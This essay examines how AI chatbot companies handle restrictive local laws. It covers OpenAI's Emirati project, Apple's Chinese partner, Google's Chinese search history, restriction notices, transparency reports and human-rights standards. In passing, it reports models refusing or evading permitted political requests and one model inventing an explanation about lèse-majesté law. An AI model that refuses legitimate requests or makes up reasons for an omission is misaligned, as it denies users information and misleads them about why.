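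OpenAI's red lines for all deployments would still apply to it. They prohibit using the company's models for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. A chatbot that promotes a government's views to its citizens could well violate them, while one that helps officials draft letters in the government's preferred style probably would not. The phrase "political line" could refer to either use.

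Albergotti also reports that OpenAI adapts its models for local markets in post-training, because retraining them from scratch would cost too much. Political restrictions could therefore end up in the weights of the Emirati version, where they would be harder to list and disclose than rules in a filter.

OpenAI had financial ties to its partner, G42. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* dates the partnership to October 2023. In October 2025, MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in a sale that valued OpenAI at $500 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was seeking another $50 billion at the time of the report. It is harder to refuse a customer who is also an investor, but none of this shows that money affected the terms of the project.

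OpenAI has since expanded its work in Abu Dhabi. Altman signed four agreements there on 2 November 2026, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026). The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports that the agreements followed a meeting with the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed.

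Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) lists the subjects of the deals as government services, energy, investment and education. In the first pilot, AI will help check applications to import food, and officials will make the final decisions. Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, quotes a senior official who dates the partnership to early 2026. Semafor published its report at about that time, but this doesn't prove that the partnership is the project Semafor described.

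OpenAI does not appear to have announced releasing the version Semafor described, and nobody has shown publicly that it follows a political line. The education agreement may matter more for access to information than the one on government services. A government can promote its views more easily in a history lesson than in a food permit, and pupils can't easily choose a different chatbot for their schoolwork.

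OpenAI is also piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapted to the country's curriculum and teaching methods. Estonia has a free press, and a national version there need not involve censorship. But the student version is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI sells to schools and universities, so it too may fall outside the commitments for consumer products.

OpenAI announced its program for such projects, OpenAI for Countries, in May 2025. It offered governments help with data centers and "customized ChatGPT to citizens" (OpenAI, 2025). It described the program as a way to spread "democratic AI", which included preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The UAE, where political parties are illegal, fits that description poorly. If the program does provide customized versions directly to citizens, it will matter whether OpenAI or a local partner runs them, because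 the consumer commitments clearly cover only versions that OpenAI runs.

### Apple and a Chinese partner

A company can also have a local business apply the restrictions. Apple's AI features can pass some requests to ChatGPT, but not in China, which OpenAI doesn't serve. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold there. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's software would filter the output of Apple's own models to meet the Chinese government's requirements. The plan needed approval from Chinese regulators. A year earlier, Samsung had similarly used Baidu's AI in its Galaxy S24 phones for China.

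The local partner has experience with the filing process and with what regulators reject, so the foreign company doesn't have to write the restrictions itself. The arrangement makes it harder for users to find out who decided what. Someone who notices an omission on an iPhone might blame Apple, and Apple could refer them to Alibaba.

Apple's 2025 rules for China also combined several signs of location. Its AI features did not work on devices bought in mainland China. On a device bought elsewhere, they stopped working only if the user was both in mainland China and had a mainland Chinese Apple account. A Canadian visitor to Shanghai could therefore keep using them, while a Shanghai resident who had bought an iPhone in Tokyo could not use them at home.

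### A full answer with a warning

Google once warned users about a government restriction without removing any results itself. In May 2012 it began telling people in mainland China when a search term was likely to break their connection because of government blocking, and suggested that they try different wording. The authorities interfered with the feature, and Google dropped it that December.

A chatbot could give the user in Bangkok the list of criticisms and then add two sentences on the penalties under Article 112 and the kinds of posts that courts have punished. The user would lose no information and would learn what is dangerous to post. If OpenAI added this text for local reasons, its policy would require it to identify the text as an addition.

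The warning has to be accurate, but the model that Yin and colleagues trained often cited rules that an automatic check couldn't confirm. A warning about a law that doesn't exist could frighten someone out of doing something legal. It would be safer for lawyers to write and date a small number of warnings about the laws most likely to put users in prison, and for the service to insert that text when it applies.

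Even an accurate warning doesn't satisfy a government that has banned the information. If a Thai court ordered a company to stop providing criticism of the monarchy, it would probably not let the company keep providing it with a warning that the criticism is illegal.

### Published rules for users, companies and models

Companies' published rules on local law mostly concern what users may do. All six developers in the Oversight Board's test have such rules, but the Board found it unclear what principles the companies themselves follow when local laws conflict with human rights standards.

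The wording of such terms can matter. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* prohibited uses barred by any "law, regulation, government order, or decree". Taken literally, that would let a minister limit by decree what a newspaper could build with the service. A 2025 copy of Microsoft's *Code of Conduct* for its AI services instead restricts uses that affect individuals in ways that a law or regulation prohibits. Both texts give Microsoft grounds to act against a customer, but neither means that the model will block a prohibited use.

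According to Microsoft's *Achieving our mission*, when a government demands user data or the removal of content, the company verifies that the demand is valid, binding and consistent with the rule of law. This works well for a court order to remove a web page, but is harder to apply when an official complains that a chatbot is disrespectful, because there may be no formal demand to verify.

Until February 2025, Google's AI principles included a pledge not to develop technology whose purpose violated widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google then replaced this with a promise to use oversight and due diligence to align the technology with those principles. This commitment to a process leaves Google more freedom to decide whether a particular country's rule is acceptable.

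The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 says that, whatever instructions a business customer gives, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's 2025 Spec tells the model to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, subject to its rules on privileged information. These rules favor open refusals over evasive answers, but they don't require the model to mention a law or a government.

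xAI puts the emphasis on the user's wishes. The Board quotes its aim to "maximize" user control, and the Grok model in the Board's test wrote every critical flyer and poem. Yet X has restricted Grok's posts in Turkey and its images in several countries, so the aim doesn't settle what the company will do when a government has leverage over it.

Meta has more developed procedures for Facebook and Instagram than for its AI models. When a post breaks a local law but not Meta's own rules, the company can hide it in that country and leave it up elsewhere. In 2024, following the Board's advice, Meta began telling users when it had removed their content because of a government request. Applying the same procedure to Llama would be difficult. Meta published the model's weights, so it can't see what people ask the model on their own computers or show them a notice.

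### What a restriction notice should contain

Suppose a Thai court ordered a company to withhold criticism of the monarchy from users in Thailand. The answer could include this notice: "We have left out criticism of the royal family for users in Thailand because of a court order of 3 March under Article 112 of the Criminal Code. We have not removed anything else."

Without the last sentence, someone who sees one omission may distrust the whole answer. The notice could also link to a public page with the order, any expiry date, and a way to report a mistake.

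Since 2016, websites have had a standard error code for pages withheld for legal reasons: 451, named after Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Under the standard, the website should explain who made the demand, under which law, and which people and material it covers. A chatbot's notice needs to include a little more, because it may concern one paragraph missing from an answer that otherwise looks complete.

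OpenAI's policy requires a notice only when something is omitted because of a legal requirement. The Board recommends one whenever a law, an explicit company policy, a formal government request or informal government pressure has influenced an answer. For example, Google changed its product without a court order after the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi. The Board's recommendation clearly covers such a case, but OpenAI's policy might not.

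To produce accurate notices, a company could store each restriction with its country, legal basis and approved notice. When a filter applied the restriction, the service would display the stored notice instead of one written by the model, and record that it had done so.

A user cannot tell such a notice from an explanation the model made up, like Gemini 3 Pro's remark about lèse-majesté laws, if both appear as ordinary text in the answer. The service should therefore display real notices separately from the model's text. It cannot do this if the company trained the restriction into the model, because no separate program detects when the restriction takes effect. A company that wants to meet the Board's standard has to restrict answers through filters or other software that leaves a record.

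A carelessly worded notice can harm the user. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where ChatGPT might tell people who ask about gay rights that their request violates the law. That could be false, because many such bans punish people who spread information, not those who ask for it. It would also leave an apparent confession in the user's chat history, where police could find it by searching the phone. The notice should state that a law restricts the service, without accusing the user of breaking it.

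Even a well-written notice reveals that the information exists and that a government considers it worth hiding. For many users, that is a useful hint about what to look for elsewhere. The company must not make the notice so specific that it repeats the forbidden claim, and OpenAI's policy prohibits disclosing the omitted content.

Notices can also create false confidence. Users who expect a notice for every omission will assume that an answer without one is complete. If a model evades a question because of its training, no notice will appear, and the user may trust the answer more than if the company had never promised notices.

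### When a government forbids the notice

Some governments keep their demands secret. When Google first published figures on government removal requests, in April 2010, it showed a question mark for China and explained that Chinese officials considered censorship demands state secrets. India's 2009 rules on blocking online content require strict confidentiality about requests and the action taken on them. A company that received such an order for a chatbot might break Indian law by mentioning the order in a notice.

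OpenAI's February policy has no stated exception for laws that would require ChatGPT both to omit something and to hide the omission. Under such a law, OpenAI would have to challenge the secrecy requirement, break its promise, or stop offering the affected product.

A company may be able to give users a vague notice where it can't give a detailed one. Google's Chinese search engine displayed a notice that it had left out some results because of local laws, regulations and policies, and Baidu has used almost the same wording. The Chinese government tolerated these notices for years. They don't identify the subject or the rule, so they fall short of OpenAI's promise, but users can still see from them that the results are incomplete.

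If a government forbids even that, a company can openly refuse the whole subject in that country, so that people at least wouldn't mistake a partial answer for a full one. It can also publish the restriction abroad, where journalists may find it. Or it can regularly publish a statement that it has received no secret orders from a given country, and stop when it receives one. Some internet companies have used such statements for surveillance orders, but it is uncertain whether courts in a restrictive country would tolerate them.

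### Reports on government requests

Notices inform one user at a time, so people need figures from the company to see what a government is asking for overall. Google began publishing these figures in 2010, Twitter in 2012 and Facebook in 2013. FIDH could report how many items Meta had restricted under Article 112 because Meta publishes such counts.

The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies disclose how they respond to government requests that affect training, fine-tuning, pre-release review, and operation after release. It also asks them to publish a policy for handling government demands that conflict with international human rights law. Social media companies have worked on such policies through the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, civil society organizations, academics and investors.

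The Board adds that model developers should use standard documents, such as model cards, to describe their risk mitigation to the businesses and governments that build on their models. A bank or newspaper in Berlin could then find out whether a model it uses has a restriction developed for another country.

A chatbot company can't count deleted posts, so its report would need different figures. The company could list each restriction with the country, subject and legal basis, the number of answers affected, and the number of requests it refused. It should also record changes to the model itself, because a single request to retrain a model could affect millions of answers in many countries but would count as only one request.

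Governments sometimes report social media posts to Meta as violations of its own rules rather than of national law. If Meta agrees, it may remove the post everywhere, so the Board advised it to publish separate figures for these requests. An official could similarly ask an AI company to treat criticism of a ruler as a breach of its safety policy. If the company agreed, the restriction would apply worldwide, and a report limited to legal orders would omit it.

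Governments can require transparency in one area and prevent it in another. Microsoft's *EU Regulation 2021/784 Terrorist Content Regulation (TCR) Transparency Report* page also includes monthly reports for India, which India's 2021 internet rules require. They cover user complaints and content Microsoft found through its own monitoring. The government issues confidential blocking orders under the 2009 rules, and the monthly reports don't show how many of those orders Microsoft received.

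## Whether a model should follow restrictive local law

A company that discloses its restrictions still has to decide whether to apply them. Supporters of compliance cite a state's authority over its territory, respect for local norms, the value of keeping a service available, and the safety of staff and users. Opponents cite the right to information and a company's responsibility for abuses it helps commit.

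### A state's authority over its territory

The argument from sovereignty has three premises. A state may regulate business with people on its territory. A company that offers a chatbot to users in Thailand does such business, wherever its servers are. And a foreign company has no right to choose which of the country's laws it will obey. If all three are true, the company should either stop showing users in Thailand what Thai law prohibits or leave the Thai market. The argument is most attractive in a democracy such as India, where voters can replace the government that made a law but not the managers of a company in California.

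The third premise is the weakest, because many states have limited their own authority by treaty. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers". Thailand, Turkey, Russia, India and Pakistan have all joined the Covenant. A company that resists a Thai law because it violates Article 19 is therefore asking Thailand to honor a treaty it joined. This argument is weaker for China, which signed the Covenant in 1998 but never ratified it, and for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have not joined.

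Someone still has to decide whether a law violates the Covenant, and a company with money at stake is a poor judge, which is a good reason for caution about defying courts. But even if the sovereignty argument is sound, it justifies withholding much less than some models now do. Thailand's authority over its territory is no reason to refuse a user in Brisbane, and under that argument a minister's complaint carries little weight without a legal order.

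### Norms that outsiders may misjudge

Developers may also offend people without breaking any law. They often know little about customs in the countries they serve, so one could argue that they should defer to local judgment about what to leave unsaid.

Governments often claim to speak for local custom, and their claims can be wrong. *Testimony of Google Inc* (Schrage, 2006), which defended the company's Chinese search engine before the US Congress, cited a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences survey of internet users in five cities. Large majorities wanted controls on pornography and violence, but only 7.6% wanted controls on political content. Chinese censors were evidently enforcing more than these users' standards of decency.

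Opinion can change, however. By 2007, 41% of users in the same series of surveys wanted controls on political content, according to Deborah Fallows's report for the Pew Internet Project. The change could have many causes, including state control of the news. A company that defers to public opinion in such a country may be deferring partly to the results of earlier censorship.

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the most authoritative interpretation of Article 19, allows states to restrict speech to protect public morals. But the principles behind such a restriction must come from more than one tradition, and religious or customary law alone is not enough to justify it.

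A model can sometimes respect a norm and still provide the information. Australian broadcasters often warn Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander viewers that a program contains images or voices of people who have died, so that viewers who observe mourning customs can avoid it. A chatbot listing criticisms of the Thai King could similarly use his proper title, attribute each criticism to its source, and say beforehand that some readers may find the list offensive. This is harder when people object even to a report of the words, as with blasphemy in Pakistan.

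### Google's Chinese search engine

The claim that a restricted service is better than none has had one large public test. Google launched Google.cn in January 2006, after serving Chinese users from abroad for several years. According to Schrage, the state's filters made the foreign site unreachable about 10% of the time, and the site's pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, a Chinese rival. Baidu's share of the market had risen from 2.5% in 2003 to 46% in 2005, while Google's had fallen below 30%.

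Google reasoned that if it stayed out of China, users there would end up with search engines run by companies that cared less about access to information. A local site would be fast, and Google estimated that censorship would affect fewer than 2% of searches. The company also committed to telling users when it had removed results, keeping its uncensored Chinese-language site open, and storing no email or blogs in China.

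The 2% figure is a poor measure of what users lost or gained. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 searches concern restricted subjects, and that Baidu censors all 20 while Google.cn censors 15. Both sites answer the other 980, so Google.cn improves access to information in only five searches, even though it censors just 1.5% of the total.

Human Rights Watch's *Race to the Bottom* (2006) found that Yahoo's Chinese search engine was about as heavily censored as Baidu, and much more heavily than Google's or Microsoft's. All four companies faced the same laws, so Yahoo was probably removing more than it had to. Google told users when results had been removed, though not what was missing, while Baidu did not indicate whether it had censored a search. Yahoo added a general notice in late July 2006, perhaps in response to criticism. Google's notices may therefore have made it harder for its competitors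 to defend giving none.

Google gave up the arrangement in 2010. Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) describes a cyberattack from China on Google and more than 20 other American companies. The investigation also found that outsiders had been reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human rights activists connected with China, probably through phishing or malicious software. Google (2010) cited this surveillance and further attempts to limit free speech online when it announced that it would stop censoring. It began redirecting users to its Hong Kong site that March, but officials threatened to revoke its Chinese licence. Index on Censorship's *Google adopt “new approach” in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reports that by the end of June Google was replacing the automatic redirect with a page that linked to the Hong Kong site.

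Google's experience in China counts against the hope that a foreign company's presence will gradually loosen a government's controls, since by Google's account China's controls had tightened. Google's departure doesn't prove that Google.cn had reduced access to information, because the hacking would have been a reason to leave even if the search engine had worked as Google hoped.

The terms of entry can worsen, as they did in a later Google plan. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a secret Google project to build a censored search app for China. The prototype reportedly blocked searches on subjects such as human rights and student protests. It also reportedly linked each search to the user's phone number, which would have abandoned the earlier effort to keep sensitive personal data out of reach. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the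 company could serve "well over 99 percent" of queries. His argument had the same weakness as the 2% estimate. After protests by employees and human rights groups, a Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the project was over.

MacKinnon (2010) makes a more basic objection to engagement. She describes China's system as "networked authoritarianism", in which the government accepts widespread internet use and extends its control through it. If that is right, a foreign service that is excellent for everything except politics may help the government, because satisfied users have less reason to look for ways around the controls.

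### What people do with access

The argument for engagement also depends on whether people use uncensored information when they can get it. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to a tool for bypassing Chinese censorship, and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the tool never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

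Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news by rewarding them for correctly answering quizzes about it. These students kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They became better informed about events that Chinese media had censored, more critical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. They passed some information on to their roommates, but Chen and Yang thought this was too little for it to spread through the population. The students attended elite universities, so the results may not apply to older or less educated people.

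Margaret Roberts's *Censored* (2018) offers an explanation for the weak demand. Most Chinese censorship makes information inconvenient rather than impossible to get, for example by slowing a page or making people find a VPN, and most people don't care enough about politics to go to the trouble. Roberts calls this friction, and distinguishes it from fear of punishment and from flooding, in which the government distracts people with other material. People who notice censorship may resent it and look for more information, so a government has reason to prefer obstacles that are hard to notice.

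Suddenly blocking a popular service can lead people to get around censorship. When China blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got VPNs to keep sharing photographs. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that some of them went on to join Twitter and Facebook and to read Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Something similar happened in Italy, a free country, when its data protection authority had ChatGPT temporarily blocked in 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found more interest in VPNs and greater use of the anonymity network Tor. They also found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

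These findings support both sides. If a company withdraws its chatbot, most people probably won't try hard to find a replacement that answers political questions, although a sudden withdrawal may push some heavy users to get a VPN. If the company stays but its chatbot gives evasive answers, few users will look elsewhere for what is missing. The claim that a restricted service is better than none therefore depends heavily on whether the service discloses its omissions.

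An uncensored chatbot might reach more people than the tool in Beijing did. Someone who already uses it for homework can ask a political question in their own language without installing anything or learning which foreign newspapers to trust, though they still have to think of the question. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested this by giving people in a restrictive country an uncensored chatbot and following what they ask, learn and do, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

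### Testing a law against Article 19

The right to information is not absolute. A restriction is compatible with Article 19 only if it passes three tests:

1. A law provides for it, in terms precise enough for people to know what they may do.
2. It serves one of the aims that the Covenant lists, which are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.
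3. It is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, which means that no less intrusive measure would do.

The government has to justify the restriction. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, it must show a direct and immediate connection between the particular expression and the threat.

France's ban on publishing new opinion polls on the day before an election or on election day plausibly passes the test. The rule is clear, and it protects the election from late figures that nobody has time to check. The Committee accepts that states may restrict polling immediately before an election. The ban is also narrow. Earlier polls can stay online, so a chatbot could still tell a user in Lyon what last week's polls found. The ban used to cover a full week, but France's highest criminal court ruled in 2001 that this violated freedom of expression, and parliament shortened it. The ban is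 weakest on necessity, because French voters can read about late polls on Belgian and Swiss websites.

Thailand's Article 112 fails this test. The law is published, but courts have applied it so broadly that people can't easily tell what it prohibits. Protecting a person's reputation is a permitted aim, and the Thai authorities also treat the article as a matter of national security. Even if both aims are genuine, the law is not proportionate. The Committee considers heads of state legitimate subjects of criticism and opposes heavier penalties imposed solely because of who was insulted. Ordinary defamation in Thailand carries at most two years in prison, compared with 15 under Article 112. The Committee also considers prison never appropriate for defamation and wants defendants to be able to argue that what they said was true. Thai law allows that defence in some ordinary defamation cases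 but not under Article 112.

The test also creates difficulties for democracies. The Committee opposes general bans on mistaken opinions about the past, which casts doubt on laws against Holocaust denial. But in 1996 it accepted France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson because his statements could encourage antisemitism. A company that used the test honestly would have to examine French and Indian laws as well as Thai and Chinese ones, and would sometimes be unsure of the answer.

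Defenders of compliance can correctly object that the Covenant binds states, not companies. A company doesn't violate it when its chatbot declines to write a poem, so an argument against compliance must also rest on a standard for businesses.

### What the standards ask of a company

The main standard is the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the United Nations Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognized human rights. When the two conflict, companies should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights. According to the official commentary, they should do this as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate their efforts.

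Telling companies to obey local law and honor international human rights standards is of limited help, because a company can't always do both. *When national law conflicts with international human rights standards*, by Smit, Griffith and McCorquodale, notes that guidelines from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, ask companies to honor the standards only as far as they can without breaking domestic law. In interviews for the paper, company lawyers and other staff described a range of responses between full obedience and leaving the country. Some companies comply in a limited way, delay, or challenge the law in court, and some practise what the paper calls "responsible non-compliance".

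The Global Network Initiative, whose members have included Google, Microsoft and Facebook, has more practical rules. Its *Implementation Guidelines* tell companies to ask the government to put its demand in writing, with the legal basis and the name of the official responsible. The guidelines also tell companies to interpret both the demand and the government's jurisdiction narrowly, tell users what they have restricted and on whose authority, and go to court in suitable cases.

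Suppose a Thai official calls a chatbot company and asks it to stop insulting the monarchy. Under these rules, the company would ask for a written order. If a court then ordered it to withhold one allegation about the King's finances, the company would withhold it only from users in Thailand and keep answering their other questions about the monarchy. It would also tell those users about the omission and consider an appeal.

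The Global Network Initiative (GNI) has begun to apply this approach to AI. In its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, it tells companies to assess each government demand for legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality, and to resist or limit their compliance when a demand doesn't meet these standards. It also warns governments that controls on what goes into a model are likely to have disproportionate effects, while controls on outputs can be narrower. Retraining a model to undo a mistake is also difficult, so companies have both a human rights reason and a technical one to prefer a filter for one country over a change to the weights.

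A company can interpret a restrictive law narrowly only if the law leaves room for interpretation. China's national standard leaves almost none, because it calls for a model to refuse nearly all of a set of prohibited questions, so a company has to choose between complying and staying out of China. Global Network Initiative's *The Operation of the GNI Principles when Local Law Conflicts* leaves that choice to members but asks them to assess the effects on human rights before entering or leaving a country, including whether their presence would "endanger or empower users". Independent assessors review each member, but their detailed reports are confidential, so users can't verify much of the result.

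### Helping a government do harm

Even a company that obeys the law can be complicit in an abuse. According to the commentary on the Guiding Principles, people may consider a company complicit if it appears to benefit from someone else's abuse. The legal standard is higher, since a company generally must knowingly give practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on a crime.

A chatbot that withholds a criticism of the King falls well short of the legal standard in most cases, because it contributes to censorship but doesn't put anyone in prison. Handing over a user's conversations is different because it can lead to imprisonment. Human Rights Watch reports that Yahoo gave the Chinese authorities information about four government critics, whom courts then convicted. One was the journalist Shi Tao, who had used a Yahoo account to send abroad a summary of official instructions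 on covering the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. He was serving a 10-year sentence when the organization published its report.

Companies often reply that a local competitor would do the same if they left. This can be a serious argument about censorship, since Baidu was censoring before Google arrived. The argument is much weaker for user data, because Shi may have trusted Yahoo more than a Chinese service, and if so, Yahoo's presence put him in more danger. The Guiding Principles also reject the idea that good done elsewhere makes up for a failure to respect human rights. A company therefore can't justify handing over a dissident's conversations by pointing to the millions of people it helps with homework.

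Under the Guiding Principles, a company that is complicit in abuse doesn't always have to leave. If it has influence over the government or a local partner, it should use that influence. If it has none and can't gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account who would suffer. If it stays while the abuse continues, it must be able to show that it is trying to reduce the harm, and it must accept the consequences for its reputation.

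### Threats against staff

A government can make this choice harder by threatening employees. In September 2021, during a parliamentary election, Russia demanded that Apple and Google remove an app in which Alexei Navalny's supporters recommended candidates. Both companies removed it from their Russian stores after officials threatened to prosecute their local staff. Few people would say that the companies should have let their employees go to prison to keep the app available.

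The GNI allows for such cases by telling companies in its guidelines to carry out their commitments in a way consistent with the safety and liberty of staff. The objection to complying is that it rewards the threat and makes another more likely. A company can reduce the danger by keeping employees with access to its models or user data out of the country, but some governments require local offices, partly so that they have someone to threaten. The argument for complying to protect staff is strong when the danger is real and immediate, but it doesn't justify continuing the restriction after they are safe or extending it to users in other countries.

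### Whether a refusal protects the person asking

The Oversight Board found that models sometimes mention the user's safety when they refuse a political request. But refusing may not protect the user, because copies of the question may already exist in several places by then.

| Record | Who holds it | How the authorities could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history on a phone or laptop | The user | By searching the device |
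| Conversation in an online account | The chatbot company | By a legal demand, or by forcing the user to log in |
| Conversation in a work or school account | The chatbot company, and often the employer or school | By a demand to either |
| Text sent to a search engine or connected app | Another company | By a demand to that company |
| Time and destination of the connection | The internet provider | By a demand to the provider, though encryption hides the text |

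Refusing to answer does not remove any of these records, and deleting the conversation may not remove them immediately. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. The requirement lasted until that September.

Where a company stores conversations affects who can demand them. Schrage told Congress that data may fall under the jurisdiction of the country where it is stored, which is why Google kept Gmail out of China. Some governments now require local storage. Since September 2015, Russian law has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in Russia, and the authorities blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. In 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts, and the keys needed to decrypt them, to data centers in China run with a state-owned partner.

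OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* lists 10 places, including India and the United Arab Emirates, where eligible business and education customers can choose to keep their conversations, files and backups. In the Emirates, OpenAI can also run the model locally for these customers. These options don't cover personal accounts. A student at a university in Abu Dhabi could therefore have school conversations stored in the Emirates and personal ones stored elsewhere, and might not know that the locations differ.

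Local storage may be a sensible way to protect a bank's data from foreign governments, but it may also make it easier for local police to obtain a student's questions about political prisoners. Storing the data abroad does not fully protect the student, because a government can threaten the company's local staff or search the student's phone. Still, a company could better protect users by storing less, keeping sensitive conversations out of the country where it legally can, and offering a mode that leaves no history on the device. Each of these measures would reduce the evidence against a user more than refusing to answer would.

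Whether a warning protects the user as well as a refusal depends on what the law punishes. In Thailand, where the main known danger is repeating criticism in public, a warning protects the user better. A refusal may send the user to ask the same question in a Facebook group, where others can see it.

Under a law that punishes people for reading certain material, such as Russia's, a warning after the answer comes too late. A refusal could protect the user from liability, because the draft wording covered only people who gained access to the material. A warning before the answer would let the user decide whether to continue. But the offence requires the person to know that the material is extremist, and a saved warning followed by a request to continue could help prove that they knew.

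Warnings can also frighten people away from lawful reading. Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance, although reading them was legal. In a country where people already fear the police, a vague warning on every political question could deter as many users as a refusal would. For users in Russia, a company could put general information about the search law on a public page that they can read before starting a conversation, to keep the warning out of the record of a particular question.
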